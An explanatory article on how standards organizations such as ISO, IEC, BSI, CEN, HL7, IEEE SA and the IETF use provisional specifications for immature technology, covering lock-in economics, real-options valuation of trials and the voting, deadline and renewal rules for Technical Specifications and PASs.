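# How standards organizations handle immature technology through provisional specifications

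## What is a provisional specification?

A provisional specification is a technical document that an organization publishes for use before it treats the subject as settled. Standards organizations issue such documents when a technology is too new for a full standard, or when the drafters cannot yet agree on what the standard should contain. The documents have many names, including Technical Specification, Publicly Available Specification, Workshop Agreement and trial-use standard, and their authority varies considerably.

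A provisional specification is easiest to understand by comparison with an ordinary standard. The *Guide to participating in the development of a PAS*, from the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, describes a standard as "an agreed, repeatable way of doing something". Examples include the dimensions of a shipping container and a procedure for testing electrical insulation. BSI's *Principles of PAS standardization* (2022) gives a narrower, formal definition, taken from a vocabulary of the two main international standards organizations, ISO and IEC. Under this definition, a standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and it must be based on consensus and approved by a recognized body. A note to the definition adds that standards rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but a young technology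 has little experience to consolidate.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most fields, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical ones. Their members are national bodies such as BSI. Experts from companies, universities, governments and consumer groups draft the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. CEN and CENELEC do the same work at European level, but their national members must also adopt every European Standard as a national standard. Other organizations work without national delegations. The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) belongs to a professional society of engineers and is best known for the standards behind Wi-Fi. HL7 writes standards for exchanging health records, and the IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the protocols of the internet.

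Nearly all standards organizations claim to work by consensus. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook ISO and IEC share, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, reached by a process that tries to take every view into account. Consensus does not require unanimity. If someone keeps objecting, the committee's leaders first decide whether the objector speaks for an important part of those interests. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed. The objector can appeal but cannot veto the decision.

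Provisional documents often use this definition of consensus but require agreement from a different group of people. An International Standard requires agreement among the national bodies on the committee, followed by a wider vote. One of BSI's sponsored specifications requires agreement only within a steering group of typically 8 to 20 members, and a workshop agreement requires it only among the people who joined the workshop. Readers therefore learn rather little from the label "consensus-based" on a cover unless they know who took part.

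### Requirements and information

Standards writers divide their text into normative and informative parts. According to IEEE SA's *Body of an IEEE draft standard*, normative text is what a user needs to implement the standard, and therefore what an assessor needs to judge conformance. Informative text provides additional help.

In an imaginary document on bicycle helmets, "The strap shall hold a load of 50 kilograms for two minutes" is a requirement, which a laboratory can check. "The maker should print the size in large type" is a recommendation. A chapter on how six countries test helmets is information, and no helmet can pass or fail it.

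BSI classifies whole documents in a similar way. A specification contains absolute, objectively verifiable requirements. A code of practice contains recommendations, which users may replace with other practices once they show that the results are as good or better. A guide mostly offers information, and its advice is usually too loose to support a reliable claim of compliance.

A specification can contain mandatory requirements or only advice, whether or not it is provisional. IEEE SA publishes standards with mandatory requirements, recommended practices that set out preferred procedures, and guides that suggest alternatives. Any of the three can be a trial-use document.

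A Technical Report, which ISO, IEC and CEN also publish, is not a provisional specification, although committees often produce one when a field is new. Under ISO and IEC rules, it may not contain or imply requirements, recommendations or permissions, so there is nothing in it to comply with. Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications, however, may contain normative provisions. A committee might use a Technical Report to publish a survey of its members, describe the state of the art, or explain the reasons for a requirement that appears elsewhere.

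### How a voluntary text gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because a standards organization has published it. The obligation comes from someone else.

The simplest way to make a provisional specification binding is through a contract. If a buyer cites the document's number in a purchase agreement, the supplier must meet the specification or break the contract. BSI concedes that third parties can make one of its specifications a commercial necessity, and says it has no control over their actions.

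Certification can also put pressure on suppliers to follow a PAS, even though its use is voluntary. A company can declare that its own product conforms, or it can pay an independent body to check. BSI does not normally allow a PAS to require independent assessment for a claim of conformity to be valid, and it will not develop a PAS to support a particular certification scheme. But certifiers are free to build schemes on a PAS after publication. Once enough customers ask for the certificate, a supplier without one loses business.

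Standards gain the most force through law. A regulation can require compliance with a named document, but the link is more often indirect. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, member governments are generally expected to base their technical regulations on International Standards. In the European Union, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European Standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the matching law.

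Some provisional specifications are meant to support regulation, and others are not. Workshop agreements are not designed to support European legislation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2020). In American health care, by contrast, one purpose of HL7's trial-use standards is timely compliance with a regulatory or other government mandate, according to *Standard for trial use (STU)* from the US government's eCQI Resource Center. A contract can cite a provisional specification as easily as a full standard. But BSI warns that following a PAS confers no immunity from legal obligations, and that only a court can give a definitive interpretation of one.

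### The main types

Committees publish provisional documents when they lack either evidence or agreement. ISO describes the Technical Specification as suitable for work still under technical development and for work on which immediate agreement is impossible. In both cases, the document is meant to be used immediately and to gather feedback. CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables* similarly covers evolving technologies and rival alternatives that must coexist for a time. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* gives the most explicit list. A trial-use standard may suit a technology so new that the concepts are still forming, a draft that needs comment from a broader community, or a proposal with many negative votes that its authors cannot resolve. Readers cannot tell from the label alone which reason applies to a given document.

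Organizations also differ over what a provisional text lacks. At ISO and IEC, the path to an International Standard consists of drafts, comments and votes, so a Technical Specification mainly lacks approval. At HL7 and the IETF the missing ingredient is use. In HL7's *CodeSystem*, a list of status labels, trial-use content has already passed a ballot and won approval as an official standard, and its authors consider it ready for production systems. It has not yet seen widespread use across the full range of settings it is meant for. Content becomes "normative" after production use in many environments, and changes are then rare and tightly constrained. (Below trial use sits "draft" content, fit only for "the brave or desperate".)

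The IETF calls its entry level Proposed Standard, which is a more confusing name. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a working draft that consolidates the IETF's rules, describes a Proposed Standard as stable and well reviewed, but usually does not require anyone to have implemented it. Promotion to Internet Standard requires significant implementation and successful operation. Many protocols are never promoted and remain formally provisional even though they are established in practice. Kolkman observed in an earlier IETF process document that people use many Proposed Standards extensively as stable protocols, and that the community often sees no need to promote them.

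| Document | Issuer | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification (TS) | ISO/IEC; CEN-CENELEC have their own version | A subject still in development, or no agreement yet on a full standard | May contain requirements; ranks below an International or European Standard |
| Publicly Available Specification (ISO or IEC PAS) | ISO/IEC | An urgent market need | May contain requirements; limited life, then conversion or withdrawal |
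| International Workshop Agreement (IWA) | ISO/IEC, through a workshop outside the committees | An urgent market need | Agreement among workshop participants; limited life |
| BSI PAS | BSI, usually with a paying sponsor | Quick standardization for a new market, technology or policy interest | Not a British Standard; periodic review |
| CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA) | CEN-CENELEC | An immediate need in an innovative market, often from a research project | Not a European Standard; no national obligation |
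| Standard for trial use | HL7 | Real-world use before the content becomes fixed | Approved standard; later versions may be incompatible |
| Trial-use standard | IEEE SA | New technology, wider comment or unresolved negative votes | Approved standard with a limited life |
| Proposed Standard | IETF | Entry to the IETF's standards track | Stable and reviewed; experience of use usually optional |
| Experimental document | IETF | A public record of research or development work | Off the standards track |
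| Interim guidance | Public agencies | Advice while evidence is incomplete | Force depends on the agency's powers; the agency expects to revise it |

Interim guidance is the outlier in the table because a public agency writes it on its own authority and needs no consensus among outside interests. It belongs there because people want instructions from the agency before the evidence is in, as they do from a standards committee.

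The two kinds of publicly available specification (PAS) cause the most confusion. BSI notes that other bodies also use the name, and the documents have little in common except that they are produced quickly.

An ISO or IEC committee can develop a publicly available specification (PAS) when it decides that the market urgently needs one. The committee either prepares a preliminary text or adopts a document that an outside organization has already published, and its national members then vote on it. ISO or IEC must convert the PAS into another type of document or withdraw it within six years.

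A sponsor usually initiates a BSI PAS and pays for the work under a contract. In 2018, for example, IET's *Call for reviewers BSI PAS 1885 and PAS 11281* named the UK Department for Transport as sponsor of one PAS and the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure as sponsor of the other. A technical author writes most of the text. BSI chooses a steering group to represent the interests affected and puts the draft out for public comment, usually for four weeks. BSI's regular technical committees are rarely in charge. BSI expects to finish a PAS within a year, compared with about 18 months for a British Standard and three years for an international one. The sponsor can propose the scope and suggest members of the steering group but cannot veto the content, and BSI cannot publish the text as a PAS unless the group reaches consensus.

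A BSI PAS may apply outside the UK, and it may later become a British Standard or part of the British contribution to an international standard. Unlike an ISO PAS, however, it has not been through a vote of national bodies from several countries.

### One committee, three choices

Suppose an IEC committee on home batteries is asked for a fire test for packs with a new chemistry. The packs have been on sale for only two years, so nobody knows how they behave as they age. One laboratory heats a cell until it fails, another pierces it with a nail, and some packs pass one test but fail the other.

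The committee could wait and register a preliminary work item, which the rules provide for studying subjects not yet mature enough for a target date. Members would compare the two tests and perhaps collect the findings in a Technical Report. Meanwhile, battery makers would keep using whichever test they liked, and buyers would have no common test for comparing batteries.

It could publish provisionally. A Technical Specification could set out one of the tests as a requirement, with a request for results from the field. It could even publish both, since competing Technical Specifications may stand side by side as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. If the need were urgent, and one laboratory had already published its method, the committee could adopt that text as a PAS. From then on a maker could claim conformity, and an insurer could write the test into its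 policies. (A European committee would have one option fewer, because CENELEC's 2020 rules kept safety matters out of workshop agreements.)

The committee could instead pursue a full International Standard. It would revise drafts until its members agreed, and the national bodies would then vote. An International Standard would give the test the standing in trade law that a Technical Specification lacks. If the committee can't resolve technical disputes in the time allowed, it may publish a Technical Specification while it keeps seeking agreement. If the national bodies reject the final draft, the committee may revise the text, publish it as a Technical Specification or cancel the project.

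## Why can it be costly to standardize too early or too late?

If the battery committee acts now, it may pick the wrong fire test, and users may find it expensive to change later. Waiting leaves makers and buyers without a common test. Economists have studied both problems since the 1980s, mostly in markets where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, which they call a network effect. In an example from *Path Dependence*, an overview of this research, a railway gets more value from a track gauge when more of the lines it connects to use the same one.

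### How an early choice can persist

The typewriter keyboard is a famous example of an early choice that lasted. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters tended to jam when a typist struck them in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics completed the layout now called QWERTY.

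David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, pointed out that QWERTY's position was weak at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers had mechanisms that did not jam, and some used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main rival makers began to offer QWERTY as well.

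David, an economic historian, attributed this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices owned, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Each new user therefore made QWERTY cheaper for the next. Retraining typists was also expensive, while rearranging a machine's keys was fairly cheap, so makers adapted their machines to the typists.

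David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color, which makes that color more likely next time. An extra ball matters most when the urn holds only a few. If the advantage of being ahead keeps growing without limit, one color eventually fills nearly the whole urn, but nobody can predict which.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. It shows that small chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily undo the result. In one example, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, while technology B gives 4. B improves faster and becomes the better choice after about thirty adoptions. But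 if each newcomer considers only the current payoff, everyone chooses A, so B is never adopted enough to overtake it.

A provisional specification can give a design the same kind of head start. Even if the committee sees the specification as a request for feedback, laboratories buy equipment to run the test it describes, and engineers build products around it. Websites similarly came to depend on browser prefixes, the labels that marked unfinished features as experimental.

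### How strong is the evidence for lock-in?

The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong standard is much weaker than the story's fame suggests. David based that claim on a comparison with the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from the Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work, and an Apple advertisement that promised 20 to 40 percent faster typing. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the history of competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. According to *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), studies found Dvorak only 2.3 to 6.2 percent faster, and QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem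 as its designers could have found in 1873. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the layout's supposed inefficiency a misconception.

The critics' more general argument concerns what should count as a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three situations in which an early choice has lasting effects:

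- The choice is durable but harmless, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left.
- The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- A better and feasible alternative is known, or was known at the time, and people still fail to get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the harmless and the unforeseeable cases are common. They count a case as a market failure only if someone could have done better with the knowledge available. They call such an error "remediable", and they believed nobody had convincingly documented one in a market.

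They also thought Arthur's example assumed too much ignorance. If adopters know that B will bring higher returns once enough people join, and know that others know it too, they can all choose B from the start. If only later adopters benefit, everybody has a reason to go last, and the example does not explain why anyone adopts either technology. And if a company owns B, it can pay the first users to join and recover the money from later ones. The market stays with A only if somebody knows that B is better but fails to profit from knowing it, while ordinary adopters know almost nothing.

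Liebowitz and Margolis tested the lock-in theory on home video recorders, where many people believed that an inferior format, VHS, had beaten Sony's Betamax. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, an early lead that should have produced lock-in under the theory. But the larger VHS cassette held more tape. When RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they recorded for four hours against Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. *Consumer Reports* rated the VHS picture better in two comparisons and the Betamax picture better in one, and found no difference in a fourth.

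Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for groups of participants that stayed with an inferior product over time and found none.

These results are good reason to doubt any claim of lock-in that rests only on a design being old and popular. They are less reassuring about standards written by committees. Sony and JVC, which developed VHS, each had a format to promote and expected to profit if it won. A committee's standard often has no comparable owner, so nobody may be willing to pay users to leave an old version. Liebowitz and Margolis also define remediable error narrowly. They count the cost of organizing a joint switch as a real cost, so if users keep an old standard because coordination is too expensive, that is not an error. This is a reasonable way to judge markets, but a committee deciding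 when to publish would still want to avoid putting users in that position.

The cases that Liebowitz and Margolis excuse as unforeseeable matter most for provisional specifications, because a committee can sometimes do something to reduce its ignorance. They discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals more about its merits. Users acting separately may try too few alternatives, because the knowledge from each trial benefits everyone and not just the user who runs it. A central planner would count that wider benefit and might experiment more. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the failure in this model could in principle be corrected.

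### The cost of waiting

Users can also stay too long with an old technology when a better one is available. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1985) models this with two firms that use an old technology and must each decide whether to switch to a new one. Each firm knows how much it wants to switch but not how much the other does. A very keen firm switches at once, and a firm that dislikes the new technology never switches. A moderately keen firm switches only if the other goes first, because it might otherwise end up alone and lose the benefits of compatibility. If both firms are moderately keen, neither switches, although both would gain from switching together.

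Farrell and Saloner used the term "excess inertia" for firms' failure to switch to a better standard because each fears the other will not follow. In their model, this does not happen when the firms have the same preferences and know it, since each can count on the other to follow. Communication also solves the problem when both firms want to switch. When only one does, communication can make inertia worse, because the reluctant firm reveals its reluctance and the other firm no longer risks going first.

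A committee lets firms discuss which design to adopt, and a published specification, even a provisional one, gives them a definite design to move to. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares negotiation in a standards organization with three other ways to reach compatibility: users can choose separately until one design wins, follow a leading firm, or use converters that make different designs work together. A good converter reduces the harm from a wrong choice, whether the committee made it early or the market made it while the committee waited.

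If no common standard appears, an industry may split into incompatible groups. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) describes American railroads that adopted different gauges and internet messaging programs that could not exchange messages. A split can suit users with different tastes, but it becomes inefficient when users want much the same thing, gain a lot from compatibility and have already spent so much that converters or a joint switch are difficult. By then some companies usually have a stake in the existing division and will oppose a common standard. Waiting can therefore make agreement harder, even though the committee knows more.

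Buyers still have an incentive to wait when a specification is provisional. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of research on network effects lists "wait-and-see" behavior among the ways coordination can fail. Buyers who expect a provisional text to change may reasonably postpone their purchases until the final version is published. If too many wait, the trial gives the committee little evidence.

David Collingridge described a related problem for governments, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is fairly easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harmful effects become clear, businesses and infrastructure have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The dilemma can arise even if users do not care about compatibility, since a factory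 may be expensive to rebuild whether or not other factories use the same process.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended making choices that are easy to correct, and monitoring the results so that errors are found while they still are. On this view, an expiry date on a provisional specification helps only if it is still practical for users to abandon the specification when the date arrives.

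### What is a trial worth?

In *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, Gaynor and Bradner (2001) used ideas from finance to work out when experimentation is worthwhile. A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder benefits if the share price rises but loses only what they paid for the option if it falls. The option is therefore worth more when the share price is harder to predict. The same reasoning applies to "real options", which are choices outside financial markets, such as whether to expand a factory after seeing how the first stage performs.

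Gaynor and Bradner describe the IETF's Proposed Standard as a set of options of this kind. Anyone may implement the protocol but nobody has to, so the internet community can see which proposals succeed before committing further. They also recommend starting with simple standards and adding features in stages. The first specification for internet email was 4 pages long, a later one was 46, and the subsequent specifications that allowed attachments took more than 100. X.400, a competing email standard from ISO's OSI family, had many more features from the beginning but failed to win over users.

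Email is a helpful illustration, but it is weak evidence that staging caused the success. Bradner held senior positions in the IETF, and he and Gaynor were explaining the internet's victory after the fact. They also acknowledge as exceptions an OSI routing protocol that succeeded and an internet protocol, Gopher, that failed. Their advice is for fast-changing technologies that already have a market, when nobody knows which features users will want. It does not cover uncertainty about whether the technology itself will work.

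The arithmetic behind the approach appears in an expanded paper. Gaynor and Bradner, in *Using Real Options to Value Modularity in Standards*, suppose that the value of each trial follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the trials are independent. The expected value of the best of n trials is then

U(n) = V + Q(n) × S.D.

V is the average value of a single design, and S.D. is the standard deviation, which measures how widely designs vary around that average. Q(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n trials is expected to exceed the average. It is zero for one trial, about 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred, so most of the benefit comes from the first few trials. (Gaynor and Bradner give roughly 0.85 for two trials, but that is the value for three. The correct value for two is 0.56.)

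Suppose a committee can choose one design now, with an expected value of $100 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. It could instead publish a provisional specification, let five such designs compete and keep the best. The best of the five would have an expected value of $100 million + 1.163 × $20 million, or about $123.3 million. If the trials and the delay cost $10 million, that leaves $113.3 million, minus the cost of moving users to the winning design.

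| Choice | Later switching cost | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| One design now | None | 100 |
| Five trials, then the best design | 5 | 108.3 |
| Five trials, then the best design | 20 | 93.3 |

The provisional route is better only if the switching cost is below about 13.3. It is ahead by 8.3 at a switching cost of 5 and behind by 6.7 at 20, although design quality is the same in both cases. A committee that wants to learn from trials should therefore care a good deal about keeping switching costs low.

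The answer also depends on how uncertain the committee is. If the standard deviation were 10, the best of five designs would be worth only 111.6, and the provisional route would be worthwhile only if switching cost less than 1.6. At 40, it would be worthwhile at any switching cost below 36.5. Running ten trials instead of five would add only about 7.5 to the original result, before subtracting the cost of the extra trials. Gaynor and Bradner similarly conclude that outsiders should be free to experiment with network services when uncertainty multiplied by Q(n) exceeds the savings from central control.

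The example is too pessimistic in assuming that users always pay to switch. Suppose instead that they start with one of the five designs and switch only if the best alternative is better by more than the switching cost. If that cost is 20, the provisional route is worth about 100, roughly the same as choosing now. But in a little under a third of cases, users would stay with a design they knew to be inferior because switching would cost more than they would gain.

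In other respects the example is too optimistic, because it leaves out any harm done during the trial. If a weak fire test lets dangerous batteries into homes, the calculation should include the resulting fires, which may be a good reason to test in laboratories before allowing wider use.

The five designs may also be less independent than they look. Competing laboratories often train their engineers in the same methods and buy the same equipment, so their designs may share a flaw. If the correlation between the values of any two designs were 0.75, the expected gain from trying five would fall by half, from 23.3 to 11.6. Subtracting 10 for the trials and the delay would leave only 1.6 to cover the cost of switching.

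Uninformative trials also reduce the expected gain. The calculation assumes that the committee can identify the best design when the trials end, but a two-year trial may provide little evidence of how batteries behave after ten years. If the correlation between a design's trial result and its true value were only 0.5, the expected gain would again be 11.6. A longer trial might provide better evidence, but it would also give users more time to build around the provisional text.

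### Two tests for the historical cases

A committee has learned from a provisional specification if evidence from its use led to a change in a later text, and the change can be traced to that evidence. Suppose the battery committee publishes a heating test, and fire investigators then report that packs that passed it are catching fire after several years of use. If the committee adds an aging step and its records cite those reports, that counts as learning. It doesn't count if the committee adds the step because a new member has always preferred it, even if the step improves the standard. A revised edition alone does not show learning, since committees also revise texts to settle disputes or tidy up the wording.

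Showing lock-in requires evidence that users knew of a better option but kept using the old one because of the cost of switching. The QWERTY keyboard is not an established case, because the evidence that Dvorak's layout is better is weak. An IETF protocol that remains a Proposed Standard for twenty years is not necessarily a case of lock-in either, since its users may be satisfied with it. Users may also stay with an old design because they have never heard of the alternative, in which case publicity might be enough to move them.

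This test is easier to meet than Liebowitz and Margolis's test for market failure. It includes cases in which staying is sensible because switching would cost more than it is worth. If an early specification led users to make the investments that now keep them from switching, the loss still results from publishing early.

A single document can pass both tests. A committee might correct one clause after reports from the field but leave another unchanged, despite knowing of a better version, because thousands of products already depend on the existing wording.

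## What do the rules require before a provisional text is published, renewed or replaced?

Committees at ISO and IEC need a formal vote to publish a provisional text, and the share of votes they need rises with the document's status. The thresholds and deadlines are in the 2026 edition of *Directives, Part 1*, in force since 5 October 2026. This edition replaces the separate supplements that set rules for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10 (Q2 2026)* (2026). The rules on renewing published documents take effect on 1 May 2027, according to a circular ISO (2026) sent its committees.

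### Starting a project

A Technical Specification (TS) starts with a written proposal, preferably with a first draft. The committee has 12 weeks to vote on it, which the chair can shorten to eight. Only participating members' votes count, not those of observers. Participating members are national bodies that have committed to active work on the committee, and two-thirds of those voting must approve the proposal.

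At least four of the members that voted yes must also nominate experts to do the work, or at least five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. A committee can ask for an exception when only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, which is probably more common with a new technology.

To start a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), ISO/IEC require only a simple majority of the participating members voting, although four or five countries must still supply experts. If an outside organization has already published the text, the chair can put it straight to a ballot.

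A country outside the committee can vote on a full standard but not on a provisional text. A full standard normally goes through a round of written comments from the national bodies and then an "enquiry", in which every national body in ISO or IEC may vote and comment. The working group writing a TS must reach consensus on the draft, but the committee can then send it directly to the final ballot. For a PAS, even the drafting stage is optional. The committee can put either document through the round of written comments first if it wants to.

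### Three ballots

A PAS needs a simple majority of the participating members voting, and a TS needs two-thirds of them. A full International Standard also needs two-thirds, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, may be negative. It must meet both conditions at the enquiry and usually again in a final vote.

Suppose a committee casts 24 votes, all from participating members. The table shows what it could publish with three different results.

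| For and against | Share in favor | PAS | TS | International Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 9 | 62.5% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 17 to 7 | 70.8% | Passes | Passes | Fails, with 29.2% against |
| 18 to 6 | 75% | Passes | Passes | Passes, with exactly 25% against |

When only participating members vote, a full standard effectively needs 75 percent support, because the one-quarter limit on negative votes is stricter than the two-thirds test. Votes from outside the committee can change the result. If participating members vote 16 to 8 and twelve other national bodies all vote yes, the total is 28 to 8. The standard passes with exactly two-thirds of participating members in favor, because only 22 percent of all votes are negative. If participating members vote 18 to 6 and four other bodies split evenly, the total is 20 to 8, and the standard fails because nearly 29 percent of the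 votes are negative.

ISO and IEC do not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical reasons. If two of the nine objectors in the 15 to 9 ballot gave no technical reasons, the count would become 15 to 7, or 68 percent in favor, which is enough for a TS. The same omission in the 17 to 7 ballot would change the count to 17 to 5, and the failed standard would pass.

Abstentions matter more when a technology is young, because the rules encourage a national body to abstain if it lacks expert input or agreement at home, and many countries may then be in that position. If half of the 24 members abstained, a TS could pass by 8 votes to 4, with a third of the committee in favor. Judging how widely countries supported a provisional text therefore requires the number of votes as well as the percentage.

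Objectors also have less protection in a ballot than in the discussions before it. The rules on sustained opposition do not apply to national votes at the enquiry or in the final ballot of a full standard, where the result depends on the vote count.

### When a full standard fails

If a draft standard fails at the enquiry stage, the committee chair can send out a revised draft for another vote, return it to the committee for comments, or put it to a ballot as a draft TS. The committee can also cancel the project. The options are much the same if the draft fails in the final vote.

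Publishing a draft as a TS still requires approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting. A draft that failed as a standard by 17 to 7 could therefore become a TS if nobody changed sides, but one that failed by 15 to 9 would need one opponent to switch sides, since 16 to 8 is exactly two-thirds. The technical management board, which oversees the committees, can also instruct a committee's secretariat to hand over the latest draft for publication as a TS.

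Until October 2026, ISO and IEC committees could also publish a failed standard as a PAS, which needed only a simple majority. The new edition removes that option, and ISO tells committees to use the other options instead. In a committee casting 24 votes, a draft with 13 to 15 votes in favor no longer has this fallback. It is unclear whether a committee could get around the change by starting a new PAS project with the rejected text. The general rule for a PAS requires an urgent market need and a majority, and does not prohibit reusing a rejected text.

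ISO's circular gives no reason for the removal, but the change makes the PAS label a little more informative. Readers can now assume that the committee behind a new PAS saw an urgent need and wasn't just publishing a failed standard in another form, whereas a new TS could still be the result of a lost vote.

Under the 2024 rules that ISO/IEC issued for JTC 1, the subcommittee that writes international AI standards, SC 42, could not use the ordinary PAS procedure. JTC 1 used the name PAS for a different process, which turned outside specifications into full International Standards. The 2026 edition replaces that process with a new one called the Adoption Process, and its PAS rules make no exception for JTC 1. SC 42 can therefore publish an urgent AI specification by simple majority, whereas any of its documents with requirements previously needed at least two-thirds.

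### Rival specifications

ISO and IEC allow competing PASs as well as competing TSs, but each design needs its own majority. Suppose the battery committee's 24 members are evenly divided between the heating test and the nail test. If members vote only for the test they prefer, each test gets 12 votes and neither can be published, even as a PAS. Both could pass easily if each side also voted to publish the other's test. The rule therefore works best when members who disagree about the right answer accept that they do not yet know it.

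Once the committee has adopted the heating test as a full standard, it also loses permission to publish a conflicting alternative for trial use until it revises or withdraws that standard. It therefore has good reason to be more careful about when it adopts a full standard than about when it publishes a TS.

### How long the process takes

The table adds up the formal voting and comment periods at their default lengths, leaving out the time spent writing the text.

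| Stage | PAS | TS | International Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the proposal | None | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Written comments on a committee draft | Optional | Optional | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | None | None | 12 weeks |
| Final ballot | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Total | 8 weeks | 20 weeks | 38 weeks |

The PAS total excludes the committee's decision to start the work, for which the PAS rules set no voting period. The optional comment round would add at least eight weeks to a PAS or a TS. If members ask for technical changes after the final ballot on either document, the revised text needs another ballot.

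A full standard can also move faster than the table shows. The chair may skip the comment round when the experts already agree, and a draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. In that case the formal periods total 24 weeks, only four more than for a TS, so voting periods explain little of the difference in time between an uncontroversial standard and a TS. A TS probably saves more time because fewer countries have to agree, which avoids the rounds of redrafting needed to persuade the rest.

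Administrative work can add months to the process for both a full standard and a TS. For a full standard, the committee's secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the enquiry draft once members agree on it, and up to 16 more after the enquiry closes to prepare the final text. The central office then has up to 12 weeks to send out the final draft and six to publish the approved standard. Together, these steps could add up to 50 weeks to the 38 weeks of voting and comment. For a TS, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the approved text for publication.

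After members accept a proposal, the project has 36 months to reach the final approval stage. If it misses that deadline, the central office cancels it automatically. The office also cancels a full standard that hasn't reached the enquiry six months before the deadline. A full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, but a TS or PAS can't get any.

The time limit for developing a text does not include the preliminary work item, which the new rules limit to 24 months. It also pauses while several laboratories test a method and compare results. In the battery example, the committee could compare the heating and nail tests across laboratories without using up its 36 months.

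The rules make no similar allowance for evidence from the field, so the committee can't keep a project open for eight years to learn how packs behave in people's homes over that time. Even with the preliminary study and the extension, it has at most six years, not counting any pause for laboratory testing. It must either publish before it has the evidence or stop and start again later. The deadline therefore pushes committees towards provisional documents in fields where evidence is slow to gather.

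Publishing a TS before a full standard adds only about eight weeks of formal voting and comment, for a total of about 46 weeks compared with 38 for going directly to the standard. Converting the TS requires approval by two-thirds of the participating members voting. The committee then skips the proposal ballot, and the remaining stages take 26 weeks at default lengths. The extra eight weeks are worthwhile if the committee learns something useful between the two publications.

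### Renewal and expiry

Under the 2024 ISO/IEC rules, a committee had to review a Technical Specification (TS) within three years of publishing it. IEC set the exact review date using a date the committee had agreed in advance. In JTC 1, the rules recommended renewing a TS only once and keeping it for no more than six years, but a committee could keep it longer.

Under the 2026 rules, the committee chooses a year as the "stability date" for every document, and users can expect the text to stay the same until the end of that year. For the first edition of a TS, the date may be up to five years away. Before the date arrives, the committee must decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw the document. It can confirm a TS any number of times, for up to 12 years each time, and there is no maximum life.

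A PAS still has to end within six years. IEC previously allowed only two years, with one extension of two more. ISO already allowed six years, but in two periods of three, so the committee had to make a decision halfway through. The new rules no longer require that decision.

CEN, the European organization, reviews its own TSs on a shorter cycle. Under CEN's *Review of Technical Specifications*, a page dated June 2023, a review begins three years after publication and again three years after each renewal. National members have 20 weeks to vote, and the committee then decides whether to convert the TS into a European Standard, renew it, replace it with a new edition or withdraw it. The committee can renew a TS any number of times but must give a valid justification each time.

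| Document | Time to first review | Renewal | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS in JTC 1, 2024 rules | 3 years | Once recommended | 6 years recommended |
| TS at ISO and IEC, from May 2027 | Up to 5 years | Up to 12 years each time, without limit | None |
| PAS at ISO and IEC, from May 2027 | Up to 6 years | Not beyond 6 years in total | 6 years |
| TS at CEN | 3 years | 3 years each time, with a justification | None stated |

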